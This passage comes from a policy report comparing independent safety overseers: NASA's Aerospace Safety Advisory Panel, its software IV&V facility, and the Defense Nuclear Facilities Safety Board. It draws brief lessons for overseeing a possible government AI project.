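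An agency can easily accept a general warning without changing anything, because the warning does not specify what to inspect before the next flight. When the panel said that budgets were inadequate, NASA could sincerely agree and still launch on schedule. If the panel had pointed to the record of foam strikes and asked NASA to test what foam does to the edge of a wing, NASA would have had to produce a test result or explicitly refuse.

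The best argument for general warnings comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The board said NASA had believed that a "mature" Shuttle could fly without continual engineering attention to the anomalies on each mission. ASAP had criticized that belief in 1995, so it had identified an attitude that later helped NASA to tolerate the foam.

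However, the panel did not recognize the problem when it got worse. The accident board concluded that several practices from before Challenger had returned by the time of Columbia's last flight, including "inadequate concern over deviations from expected performance" and a silent safety program. A year earlier, ASAP had praised NASA's safety practices as excellent and reported that the six launches of 2001 had no significant in-flight anomalies. Its members were looking for a decline caused by age and lack of money, and they had apparently accepted the program's own view of which anomalies were significant.

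### The resignations of 2003

The accident board described ASAP as "independent, but often not very influential". The Kraft episode is good evidence that the panel often lacked influence, but NASA ignored other panels too. After reviewing more than 50 reports on NASA and the Shuttle, the board concluded that managers had lost the ability to accept criticism and had rejected the recommendations of many panels. A NASA team that examined the Shuttle in late 1999 had warned against accepting a risk because earlier flights had survived it. The word "independent" is also somewhat generous, because NASA had replaced most of ASAP's members two years before the accident.

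Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee said ASAP had failed to spot potential danger signs and that NASA should reconstitute it, according to CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*. This criticism was accurate about the foam but less fair about the panel's warnings on funding, which Blomberg had given in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2001 and to the House the following April. In most years Congress gave the Shuttle slightly less than the President requested, sometimes because NASA had asked for the reduction.

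The panel continued to press NASA after the accident. Cowing (2003) reported in *Safety Panel to NASA* that in March 2003 the panel's members told O'Keefe to stop studying escape systems and start building one that would work in every phase of flight. The recommendation accompanied the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2002* (2003), which the panel had completed before Columbia was lost. The panel also wanted each flight's safety officer to be more independent of the officials running the flight. Its chair, Shirley McCarty, said NASA had not been receptive.

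All nine members and both consultants resigned that September. In a letter included in NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), McCarty told O'Keefe that the resignations would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel". She spoke more bluntly to The New York Times about the members' frustration: "One wants to get out of the way when you're in the way." O'Keefe named nine new members in November, under another new charter.

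## The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel since 2003

### The new charter

O'Keefe signed the panel's new charter on November 18, 2003. The agency's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, said that none of the nine new members was a current or former NASA employee or contractor (NASA, 2003). They included Delta Air Lines' vice president for safety, a former Air Force chief of safety and the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. O'Keefe reappointed one member of the old panel, Walt Cantrell, a retired admiral.

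The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2004) reprints the charter, which required four reports a year instead of one and set members' terms at two years, renewable up to a total of six. NASA presented the two-year terms as a way to stagger appointments and bring in fresh perspectives, but they also let an Administrator drop a critic sooner. The current charter sets six-year terms.

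O'Keefe also promised the panel technical help from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA set up after the Columbia accident to run its own tests and analyses of risky projects. This addressed a weakness of the old panel, whose small staff could hardly repeat NASA's analyses. If the new panel could assign such work to the center, it would depend less on the programs' own figures. But the center's engineers also work for NASA. Neither the 2003 charter nor the current one mentions them, so the panel had the Administrator's promise but no right to their help.

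The 2003 charter had the panel report to the Administrator and did not mention Congress. The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 required an annual report to both. The amended law, as given in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2477*, also required the panel to advise both on NASA's "management and culture related to safety".

These reforms clearly improved the panel's independence on two of the seven measures, the agenda and publication. O'Keefe revoked administrative procedures that NASA had added over the years and let the members develop their own agenda, although a NASA official still approves the agenda of each meeting. Congress is now entitled to receive the panel's findings.

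The other five measures changed little. The Administrator still appoints every member. The panel has no legal right to see documents, no power to halt work and no right to a reply. NASA still pays for it. The 2003 charter estimated the panel's costs at $555,000 a year, with three full-time staff. NASA's current charter allows $700,000 and at most two, an increase in funding much smaller than inflation since 2003.

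O'Keefe's choice to exclude NASA veterans did not last, because it was never made a rule. By 2026 the panel's chair, Susan Helms, was a former NASA astronaut, as were Charlie Precourt and Kent Rominger, two of the members who spoke publicly for the panel.

The public record has also become less complete. NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* lists several sets of minutes for most years since 2004, but in August 2026 the latest were from February 2024. The panel was still meeting in public, but people could learn what it said only by listening in or relying on reporters.

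### Starliner

The main test of the rebuilt panel was Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014, three years after the Shuttle retired, NASA gave fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. NASA wanted two different vehicles so that one could fly if the other could not, as *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains. Under this commercial crew program, the companies developed the capsules and NASA bought transport as a service, so its engineers saw less of the work than they had on the Shuttle.

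In its report for 2014, the panel complained that NASA had not given it the information it needed to judge whether the program would be safe. It testified about the program to a House subcommittee in February 2015 and again in January 2018.

Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew, and a software error kept it from reaching the station. At a public meeting on February 6, 2020, the panel disclosed a second software error from the same flight. It could have made thrusters fire wrongly when the capsule separated from its service module, the section that holds most of the propulsion system. Engineers had found and corrected the error while Starliner was in orbit, and the panel contributed by telling the public before NASA or Boeing did.

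Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the capsule could no longer move forward. Wilmore had to fly it by hand until four of the thrusters worked again and it could dock. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September. Wilmore and Williams had expected to stay eight to 14 days but came home the following March in SpaceX's capsule.

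NASA did not declare a mishap during the Starliner mission, and the panel was slow to object. According to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) commended the agency's handling of the flight but also revealed another fault. By December 2025 the panel was much more critical. Precourt told a public meeting that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew returned. This was a good point, but a NASA-commissioned team investigating the flight had finished its report a month earlier and had also recommended classifying the flight as a mishap. The panel may have reached its view independently or learned from the investigators.

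### What the investigation found

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the three root causes they identified, all of them organizational:

- NASA had been too "hands-off" early in the program to learn enough about the capsule.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them.
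- NASA's program office wanted two successful companies, and accepted more risk to get them.

Some of the thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. As with the Shuttle's O-rings and foam, managers had seen the fault on earlier missions that ended safely.

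The investigators also described how hard it was to disagree during the 2024 mission. Some people felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill".

An outside panel should be useful in these conditions because its members do not need the program to succeed, but it could only have helped if it had the data. *NASA on Starliner too much freedom caused the failure*, a post on the opinion blog Behind the Black, quotes the investigators as writing that the program's agreements prohibited NASA's teams from giving feedback during key design phases. NASA had too little data to understand fully how Boeing had qualified the capsule. The panel complained about openness, but even completely candid managers could not have given it information they had never obtained from Boeing.

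The case also provides mixed evidence about competition. SpaceX's capsule gave NASA a way to bring the astronauts home, which no advisory panel could have provided. However, SpaceX had no role in checking Boeing's thrusters, and NASA's managers were more tolerant of the weaker competitor because the agency wanted to keep two.

### The mishap declaration

Jared Isaacman became Administrator in December 2025. On February 19, 2026, he released the investigators' report at a news conference that NASA had announced less than two hours earlier. He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, and put its cost at about 100 times the category's $2 million threshold.

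Isaacman (2026), in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, began by telling NASA's staff that the panel would brief Congress within the next week. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* suggests that this may explain the hurried news conference. If so, the 2005 reform gave NASA a reason to speak first, because it knew Congress was about to hear the panel's criticism. The evidence is circumstantial. The report had been ready since November, and the new Administrator might have published it when he did even without the briefing.

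By June 2026 NASA had changed some of what the panel had criticized. Rominger reported that the program had clarified roles and responsibilities during missions and that Boeing's mission managers now worked directly with NASA's, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). NASA had also created a team to ensure that a full plan for qualifying the propulsion system was in place before the next, uncrewed flight. The thrusters' overheating was still unresolved, and Starliner had no launch date.

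### The report for 2025

The panel published its report for 2025 on February 25, 2026. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* lists three formal recommendations. The panel asked NASA to write contracts that give the agency enough technical insight to manage the risks it is responsible for. The panel also wanted a rule requiring NASA to declare a mishap or close call promptly after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. The third was to reexamine Artemis III, the planned Moon landing.

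The panel concluded that Artemis III "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety" as planned. SpaceX's lander, Axiom's spacesuits, refueling in space and a landing at the lunar South Pole would all have been new on the same mission, which the panel called a "stacking of firsts". It proposed spreading them over several flights. The panel also doubted that a lander six times as tall as it is wide could land safely on uneven, poorly lit ground, according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*.

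NASA published Isaacman's reply with its announcement of the report. He welcomed the criticism and said NASA was "already on the path to implementing change". He promised to reconsider when the agency should build a system, buy it or pay for a service. He did not explicitly accept or reject each recommendation.

Two days later, Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit, planned for 2027, in which astronauts would practice docking with the new landers. The landing moved to Artemis IV, in 2028. These changes were very close to what the panel had asked for, but Isaacman implied that the timing was a coincidence because NASA had been discussing them for some time. The panel's earlier warnings could still have influenced those discussions.

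The panel's warnings about staff and the space station have had less effect. In 2025, NASA froze hiring and offered employees incentives to retire, and its workforce was on course to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The panel doubted that NASA would have enough experienced people to oversee its riskiest programs. Isaacman had already issued a directive on February 6 to rebuild in-house expertise, partly by turning contractors into civil servants. This may recover some of the lost skills.

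The panel wrote that budget cuts had pushed space station operations to the "brink" of safety. The program had fewer resupply flights, spare parts and staff, so a broken component or a late cargo ship might force NASA to bring astronauts home early. The Russian section was leaking and the spacesuits were 40 years old. In June, four months after the report, Helms said the margin for managing these risks had shrunk to "an alarming level" and warned against further cuts.

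NASA cannot solve the station's budget problem alone, just as it could not pay for all the Shuttle upgrades the old panel wanted. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, thanked the panel for its "important work in providing independent oversight" (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*), but other committees decide how much money NASA gets.

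### Artemis IV and the Administrator's own plan

The reforms of 2003 and 2005 probably do not explain why NASA was so receptive in early 2026. The same rules applied throughout Starliner's development and in the years when the panel's warnings about Artemis III did not change the mission. The biggest difference was the Administrator, Isaacman, who also had little reason to defend the plans that the panel criticized. NASA had flown Starliner's crew under an earlier Administrator, Bill Nelson, and Isaacman had inherited the original Artemis III.

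Isaacman has a stake in Artemis IV because he wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029, and before China gets there. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that on October 22, 2026, the panel praised his changes to Artemis III but said it would soon formally recommend that NASA reexamine Artemis IV. Many of the first-time steps that worried the panel about the old Artemis III had moved to Artemis IV.

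This time the panel's criticism was specific. Precourt said NASA was requiring only one uncrewed landing test, followed by an engine restart. The lander would not have to take off and return to lunar orbit, which the astronauts would need it to do. He also said the panel had been told that SpaceX would need 22 launches to supply the propellant for one landing. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the number at six to eight. Isaacman thought Musk's figure was possible, but only once Starship reaches its full potential, according to Clubic's *La NASA prépare une solution à un vieux problème d'Orion*. The companies have not yet demonstrated this kind of refueling in space, so both figures are uncertain.

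The day after the panel's meeting, Isaacman confirmed the docking test for 2027 and the landing for 2028. CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* quotes him rejecting the idea that "more time, more money, and flying less will somehow make our work safer". This described the panel's position poorly, since the panel had asked for a steady series of flights with a detailed test plan for each objective.

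NASA did announce a more powerful upper stage for its rocket, which should make the landing easier. It would take the astronauts' capsule to a lower lunar orbit, so the landers would need less fuel. But United Launch Alliance, which is developing the stage, still has to qualify it to carry people, and NASA will not use it on Artemis III. If the stage is ready for 2028, its first flight with a crew could be the landing mission.

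## NASA's Independent Verification and Validation facility

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) program exists to check spacecraft software line by line. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel can question NASA's engineers, but its nine part-time members cannot do this work. In May 2014 the IV&V program had 273 people, 224 of them contractors, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). Most of them worked in two office buildings in Fairmont, West Virginia.

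### Origins after Challenger

The Challenger accident led NASA to reconsider who checked its software, although faulty software did not cause the accident. In 1986, following the Rogers Commission's recommendations, NASA created a central safety office, now called the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. Two years later the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed how NASA assessed the Shuttle's risks. It learned that the company that developed the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The council recommended giving this job to "entities separate from the [Shuttle] Program structure" and from the centers that developed and operated the Shuttle.

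Congress chose the location by requiring NASA, in its fiscal 1992 appropriation, to give West Virginia University $10 million to establish an IV&V facility. The program began in 1993, and construction of its building finished in May 1994 at a total cost of $12 million. Under the grant, the university's research corporation would own the building and pay for its upkeep.

In June 1993 a university official wrote to two of the state's members of Congress, Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan, because he was worried about that expense. NASA agreed to pay it the following month. The inspector general could not determine whether either man had intervened.

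### How the engineers check a mission's software

NASA first decides which software to check. As the NASA Office of Inspector General described the process in 2014, the chief engineer's office asks every NASA location what software it is developing. It then picks the projects that are most likely to fail and would have the worst consequences if they did. At the top of NASA's scale, one software failure could kill someone or destroy a spacecraft. At the bottom, several failures together would lose some data or inconvenience an operator.

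An advisory board then recommends which of these projects to fund, and the head of the safety office decides. If the money runs out, NASA can give a project a waiver, and the project's managers must accept the risk or reduce it some other way.

For each project it takes on, the IV&V program writes a plan that sets out who will do the work, how they will evaluate the software and how they will report. The engineers begin with the requirements, the written list of what the software must do, because a mistake there will carry through to everything built on it. They then check the design, the code and the developer's tests.

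At each stage, the facility does both verification and validation. Suppose a satellite's specification requires the software to switch to a backup gyroscope when the main one has been silent for ten seconds. Verification checks that the code makes the switch after ten seconds. Validation checks whether ten seconds is soon enough, since the satellite might by then be spinning too fast to recover. A developer's tests could easily miss a delay that is too long, because the software would pass every test written from the specification.

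When an engineer finds a problem, they log it as an issue, explain how it could affect the mission and send it to the project. The issue stays open until the project fixes the software, shows that the engineer was mistaken or accepts the risk. The engineers cannot change the code or halt a launch.

The facility's method relies heavily on specifications. Frontier AI developers train their models on data and never write down most of what the models should do, so a similar body would have much less to verify them against.

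### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, divides a checker's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts.

Checkers have technical independence if they took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem it should solve. They should also use their own analysis tools where they can, and test any tool they share with the developer, since a flaw in a shared tool could cause both to miss the same flaw in the software.

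The Fairmont facility does well on technical independence. Its engineers do not develop the software they check, and they have their own NASA testing laboratory. In 2003 the inspector general called the facility "technically independent" in a notice that SpaceNews carried.

Managerial independence requires the reviewing organization to be separate from both the developers and the program's managers. It must be free to choose which parts of the software to examine, how to examine them and which problems to pursue, and to report its findings without the developers' approval.

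The facility is only partly independent. It takes direction from the safety office but belongs administratively to the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. This keeps it apart from the centers that developed the Shuttle, as the National Research Council wanted. But Goddard also develops missions that the facility checks, including the James Webb Space Telescope. Goddard's director sits on the board that recommends which projects to fund, as do representatives of the directorates that run NASA's missions. The IV&V program's director has one seat. The engineers therefore do not decide which missions they check, even if they can work freely within each one.

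NASA can also replace the facility's leaders at short notice. NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency, reported that NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, arrived unexpectedly at the facility one December and relieved Butch Caffall of his duties there.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the checker's budget. In fiscal 2024, NASA's central account for safety and support services supplied $39.2 million of the program's $43.3 million, or about 91 percent, and mission accounts supplied the rest. A project manager who disliked a finding could therefore do little to reduce the program's budget, though NASA's leaders could cut it substantially.

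The program is financially independent of the developer if the developer is taken to be the project team, but not if it is taken to be NASA as a whole, because NASA pays for both the missions and the checks on them. A single government AI project would face the same problem if its leaders controlled the budgets of both the developers and the checkers.

### The audit of 2003

In 2003 the inspector general found that NASA had no reliable way of deciding which software needed IV&V. NASA's policy gave the facility a role in every such decision, but the agency had not given it a complete list of software projects. The staff in Fairmont tried to compile one by contacting the centers and searching NASA's websites. Their list was still incomplete and inaccurate, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), which reprints the main text of the audit, so nobody could say how many projects had not been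 assessed.

The Fluids and Combustion Facility was a $72 million laboratory that would host more than 100 experiments on the International Space Station. After auditors raised the question of whether the project needed independent verification and validation (IV&V), NASA's IV&V facility told the project's manager to assess it, and project officials concluded that it did.

The auditors found another gap at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which runs many of NASA's robotic missions. NASA's contract with the university that operates the laboratory did not mention IV&V. NASA said that changing the contract would not be prudent or cost-effective, but the next one, which took effect that October, included an IV&V requirement.

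NASA accepted the intent of the audit's recommendations but chose its own way of carrying them out. The facility's engineers could examine a project closely once they were working on it, but they had difficulty finding out which other projects existed. A right of access to documents is of little use to an overseer that does not know a project exists.

### The audit of 2014

By 2014 the auditors thought NASA was choosing the right projects but could not afford to check them all. From March 2013 to June 2014, they had interviewed officials and reviewed the program's contracts, spending and legal history. They also reviewed NASA's software inventory but did not verify it.

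NASA identified 17 projects for IV&V in fiscal 2014 and funded it for 13. The President's budget would have covered only nine, but Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more. The four projects left out were the satellite missions SMAP, ICESat-2, GRACE-FO and TDRS-L.

In fiscal 2013 the program spent a third of its money, $12.3 million of $37.5 million, on running its buildings and administration. NASA did not own the main building and had no legal obligation to maintain it, but over 20 years it had paid the university's corporation about $82.8 million for upkeep, nearly seven times what the building had cost.

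In fiscal 2013, NASA paid $3.41 million for the upkeep of a building in which the program used 20,297 square feet. It leased 27,293 square feet next door for $556,128. NASA therefore paid about eight times as much per square foot used in the first building, which it did not own. The corporation also added 26 percent to the price of anything it bought for NASA, including $2,842 on a $10,930 order of ham for a students' day.

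The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by giving up the building and moving its civil servants to Goddard. NASA agreed to study the alternatives. When its managers tried to negotiate lower costs, a university official told them the university was not interested.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had already noticed that NASA kept no proper record of the risk when a project went without IV&V. In January 2013 the panel recommended that NASA define how critical software must be to require IV&V. Any project above that level would need a formal waiver to skip IV&V, with a documented reason for accepting the risk. NASA issued new guidance, but the inspector general found that it did not explicitly require the documented reason, a large part of what the panel had asked for. NASA promised to add that requirement by June 2015.

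### Evidence of benefit

The auditors gave the example of TDRS-K, a communications relay satellite that went without IV&V. NASA identified its software as a candidate in 2009, but there was not enough money. The project's managers arranged extra checks of their own, done by people who had technical independence from the developers but not managerial or financial independence.

After launch, a software fault let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's operations, making it difficult to reach the proper orbit. Controllers fixed the fault with a software update. The NASA Office of Inspector General acknowledged that the IV&V program might not have found the fault either, but the program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyroscope. The project did not record the fault in its risk database, so engineers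 on later missions could not easily learn from it. TDRS-L, another satellite in the series, was one of the four projects without funding in fiscal 2014.

TDRS-K is a useful case because every step is visible, from the missed check to the repair in orbit. However, the program never had the chance to catch that fault. Most of the evidence for what the program does catch comes from NASA. In 2026, NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* reported that one engineer, Fletcher Newell, had identified more than 70 issues "with clear mission impact" in less than a year. They concerned Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon, and later a spacecraft called Space Reactor-1 Freedom.

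If many of those issues were as serious as NASA suggests, the program is finding a lot that developers miss. But the figure comes from NASA's account of an award it gave him, and NASA did not report how many of the issues the projects fixed. Developers might also have found some of them in their own tests.

NASA has credited its IV&V program with contributing to the Perseverance Mars rover, the Lucy asteroid mission, Landsat 9 and the Webb telescope. All four have worked, but most NASA missions would probably succeed without IV&V, so it is hard to tell how much the program helped.

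Missions with IV&V do not clearly fail less often than missions without it. SMAP had no IV&V funding in fiscal 2014 and lost its radar a few months after its 2015 launch, but the fault was in the radar's electronics, so checking the software would not have prevented it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* lists the Commercial Crew Program, which paid for Starliner, among the programs the facility supports. If the facility's engineers were already working on Starliner in 2019, they did not prevent the two software errors on its first flight.

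At $43.3 million a year, the program would pay for itself if it saved one $1 billion mission every 23 years. Any savings from finding ordinary faults early, when they are cheaper to fix, would be additional. The program could easily be worth its cost without making a visible difference to NASA's record of failures, so experience may never show whether it is. A government looking for savings could easily conclude that the checks were unnecessary.

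### The proposed cut

President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the program's funding by 68 percent, from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. The proposed cut to NASA as a whole was much smaller, at 24 percent from fiscal 2024, to $18.8 billion (NASA 2025).

NASA gave consolidation as its reason. It planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" both the IV&V program and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose help O'Keefe had promised the safety panel in 2003. Both belonged to Agency Technical Authority, a group of activities that evaluates whether NASA's projects are safe and likely to succeed. The group's funding would have fallen from $196.1 million to $69.6 million, according to The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025).

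The Dominion Post asked NASA how many employees the budget cut would affect and which functions the facility would lose. NASA answered neither question, replying that the money would "help sustain IV&V's missions at lower cost" (*NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*). NASA intended the largest part of the money, $9.9 million from the central account, for checking software in its Moon and Mars programs.

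The request would have reduced the program's financial independence as well as its size, because more of its money would have depended on the managers whose software it was checking. Mission accounts would have supplied $3.9 million of the $13.8 million, raising their share from about 9 percent to 28 percent. NASA also planned to adjust the allocations in consultation with the people who run its missions.

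West Virginia Senator Shelley Moore Capito opposed any cut that would affect the facility's workforce or mission, and Representative Riley Moore, also of West Virginia, promised to use his seat on the House Appropriations Committee to defend it. Jim Estep, the head of a local technology foundation, regretted the loss to the area's economy, as Fernandez reported in *Trump considering cuts to NASA IV&V center in Fairmont*.

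The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the reduction on safety grounds, citing the expected increase in human space flight. Congress passed the final appropriations act in January 2026. The act's explanatory statement gives the Senate committee's instructions the same weight as its own unless the statement or the act specifically contradicts them, according to excerpts in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the act's funding for the parent safety and services account at $3.0 billion, compared with the $2.1 billion NASA requested.

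This clearly defeated the proposal but did not guarantee the program its old budget. The Senate committee specified no amount for IV&V, and the parent account still received slightly less than in fiscal 2024.

The program's location in West Virginia probably helped it survive. Upkeep of the building had cost NASA tens of millions of dollars, but the building also gave the program defenders in Congress who did not depend on NASA. The safety panel has no large workforce in any member's district, so it cannot count on this kind of support.

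### The facility in late 2026

NASA has since started to bring more of the facility's work in-house. In a February 2026 workforce directive, Isaacman told the agency to "reclaim technical autonomy", according to NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive* (2026). Goddard began with Fairmont, and its acting director announced in a May memo that the center would quickly advertise civil service jobs there (NASA Watch, *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V*, 2026).

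On August 10, 49 people at the facility, including Newell, took the oath as civil servants, more than the program's entire civil service staff of 44 in 2014. Contractors still do some of the work, and one of them, TMC Technologies, announced a new one-year contract in 2026.

The change should help the facility keep experienced engineers, because their jobs will no longer depend on a company winning the next contract. NASA now employs them directly, so the change does not make them more independent of the agency. The facility's director, Wesley Deadrick, said the hiring would help it provide the "independent expertise and mission assurance that our customers depend on". Those customers include the projects whose software his engineers check, such as the Orion capsule and the new lunar landers.

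## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: powers and record to 2018

Unlike NASA's overseers, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does not get its budget from the agency it checks. But Congress refused to make the Board a regulator when it created it in 1988, so the Secretary of Energy must respond to the Board's recommendations but does not have to follow them.

### Why Congress wanted an outsider

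From the Second World War onward, the agencies that made American nuclear weapons also judged whether they were making them safely. The Department of Energy inherited both jobs in 1977. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress wrote for the Board, describes how secrecy protected this arrangement from outside pressure. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put inspectors at every commercial plant and demanded better training for operators. Little of this reached the weapons sites. An internal committee told the department in 1981 that it lagged behind the commercial industry on training, but the government was ordering more weapons, and the sites put off maintenance and upgrades to fill the orders.

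The damage became public over the next few years. Documents released in 1983 showed that the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued, and the department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from the hazardous waste laws. A federal judge rejected that argument in April 1984. Senate hearings then revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked from a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, over three decades. Four reactors at the Savannah River Site had run between 1979 and 1986 at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could handle in an accident.

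The evidence about workers' health was thinner. The department's own studies found higher risks of death from cancer and other diseases in 12 groups of its radiation workers. Some witnesses at the hearings distrusted this research because the department had a near-monopoly on it and an interest in the results.

The April 1986 Chernobyl disaster finally moved Congress to act. By then, it had good reason to doubt that advice alone would work. In the late 1950s, an advisory committee had called containment domes "essential" for the N-reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, but the government ignored its advice. A 1966 report urging major safety reforms stayed hidden for 21 years.

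### The bargain over its powers

By mid-1987 even the Department of Energy accepted that it needed some kind of permanent outside oversight body, and the debate was over how much power it should have. Representative Norman Dicks of Washington proposed an agency with a single head who could suspend operations at a weapons site. Another bill would have put the sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not want them because it said it lacked the resources and experience with weapons production.

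Senator John Glenn of Ohio wrote the bill that became the Board's statute. His version left the Board's recommendations advisory but gave the President a role when the Secretary of Energy rejected certain ones. The Senate Armed Services Committee thought this went too far. It feared that the Board would try to eliminate remote dangers regardless of cost, or that citizen groups would sue to make it do so. Tritium, a nuclear weapons ingredient that decays and must be replenished, came only from the aging reactors at Savannah River. Defense officials warned that if the country could not replace its tritium, it would be disarming unilaterally.

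The committee largely won, and the final law kept the President's role only for imminent or severe threats. The Board must consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible and aim for "adequate protection" of the public, which is a lower standard than reducing risk as far as possible.

The department's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, argued that publicity would be enough to make a Secretary take the Board seriously. Glenn was less confident, because much of what the Board and the department needed to discuss was classified. His objection would apply at least as strongly to a secret government AI project, since the public can't press the government to fix faults it isn't allowed to read about.

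### What the Board can do

The President nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them, for staggered five-year terms. At the 1987 hearings, most participants accepted that neither the Secretary nor the President should be able to remove a member at will. However, the statute as it stood in 2016, which DNFSB published with its amendments, had no clause on removal. It did protect the Board's communication with Congress by requiring the Board to send the congressional committees a copy of any legislative proposal at the same time as it sent the proposal to the White House.

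Congress authorizes the Board's funding each year and caps its staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees. The Board spent about $30 million a year in 2017 and 2018, according to OpenTheBooks' *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a compilation of federal spending figures that is a weaker source than the budget itself.

Most of the Board's work never leads to a formal recommendation. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) lists five places with resident inspectors: Hanford, Los Alamos in New Mexico, the Pantex plant in Texas, Savannah River, and the Oak Ridge and Y-12 complex in Tennessee. The inspectors watch daily operations and write weekly reports, which the Board publishes. Engineers who cover the other five sites report monthly. The Board tries to settle problems informally. If that fails, it can write to the Secretary and require a report in reply.

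In fiscal 2024, for example, the Board sent the department a letter about a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River. The plant's designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before they received any radiation. The Board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants were not designed on this assumption and asked for a written report and a briefing. The department therefore had to defend its reasoning in writing, but it did not have to change the design.

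A formal recommendation takes longer. Since 2013 the Board has had to send the Secretary a draft and allow 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version for the Secretary to accept or reject. After accepting, the Secretary has 90 days to produce a plan, or 135 days if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress, and then a year to carry it out. If the work takes more than a year, the Secretary must explain why to Congress and say when it will finish. If the work would cost too much or interfere with weapons production, the Secretary reports that to the President and Congress. The statute sets no penalty for finishing late.

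The Board cannot license a plant, write regulations, fine anyone or halt work. But Congress has twice given it something close to the power to halt a particular project. A law of December 1991 barred the Secretary of Energy from resuming plutonium work in buildings at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, until the Board was satisfied with the department's response to three recommendations. In 2008 Congress limited the next year's spending on a new nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos to $50.2 million until the Board and the head of the department's weapons agency each certified that the Board's concerns about earthquakes and ventilation had been resolved. Neither law changed the Board's general powers.

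### Earthquake safety at Los Alamos

The plutonium facility at Los Alamos, where workers make the cores of nuclear weapons, stands near a geological fault. *Defense Board Catches Los Alamos Trying to Dodge Plutonium Safety Vulnerability*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports the laboratory's own estimate that an earthquake and resulting fire could expose the public to a radiation dose of more than 2,500 rem. Such an accident is unlikely, but the department's rules call for safety controls when the possible dose approaches 25 rem.

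According to POGO, the department did nothing about this figure for a year and let the laboratory treat the danger as an accepted risk, until the Board warned that it was about to make the problem public. POGO campaigns for stronger oversight, so its account of the department's motives deserves some caution. But if the sequence is right, the Board's main contribution was to get the department to act on a calculation the laboratory had already done.

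The Board issued Recommendation 2009-2 on October 26, 2009. The Secretary of Energy, Steven Chu, accepted it on February 2, 2010, two days before the last date the law could have allowed. He delivered his plan on July 13, one day before it was due, according to the timeline in DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety*. The Board approved the plan that December, nearly 14 months after issuing the recommendation. In a letter to Chu the same day, the Board recalled that it had stressed the need for an "expeditious" safety strategy (DNFSB 2010).

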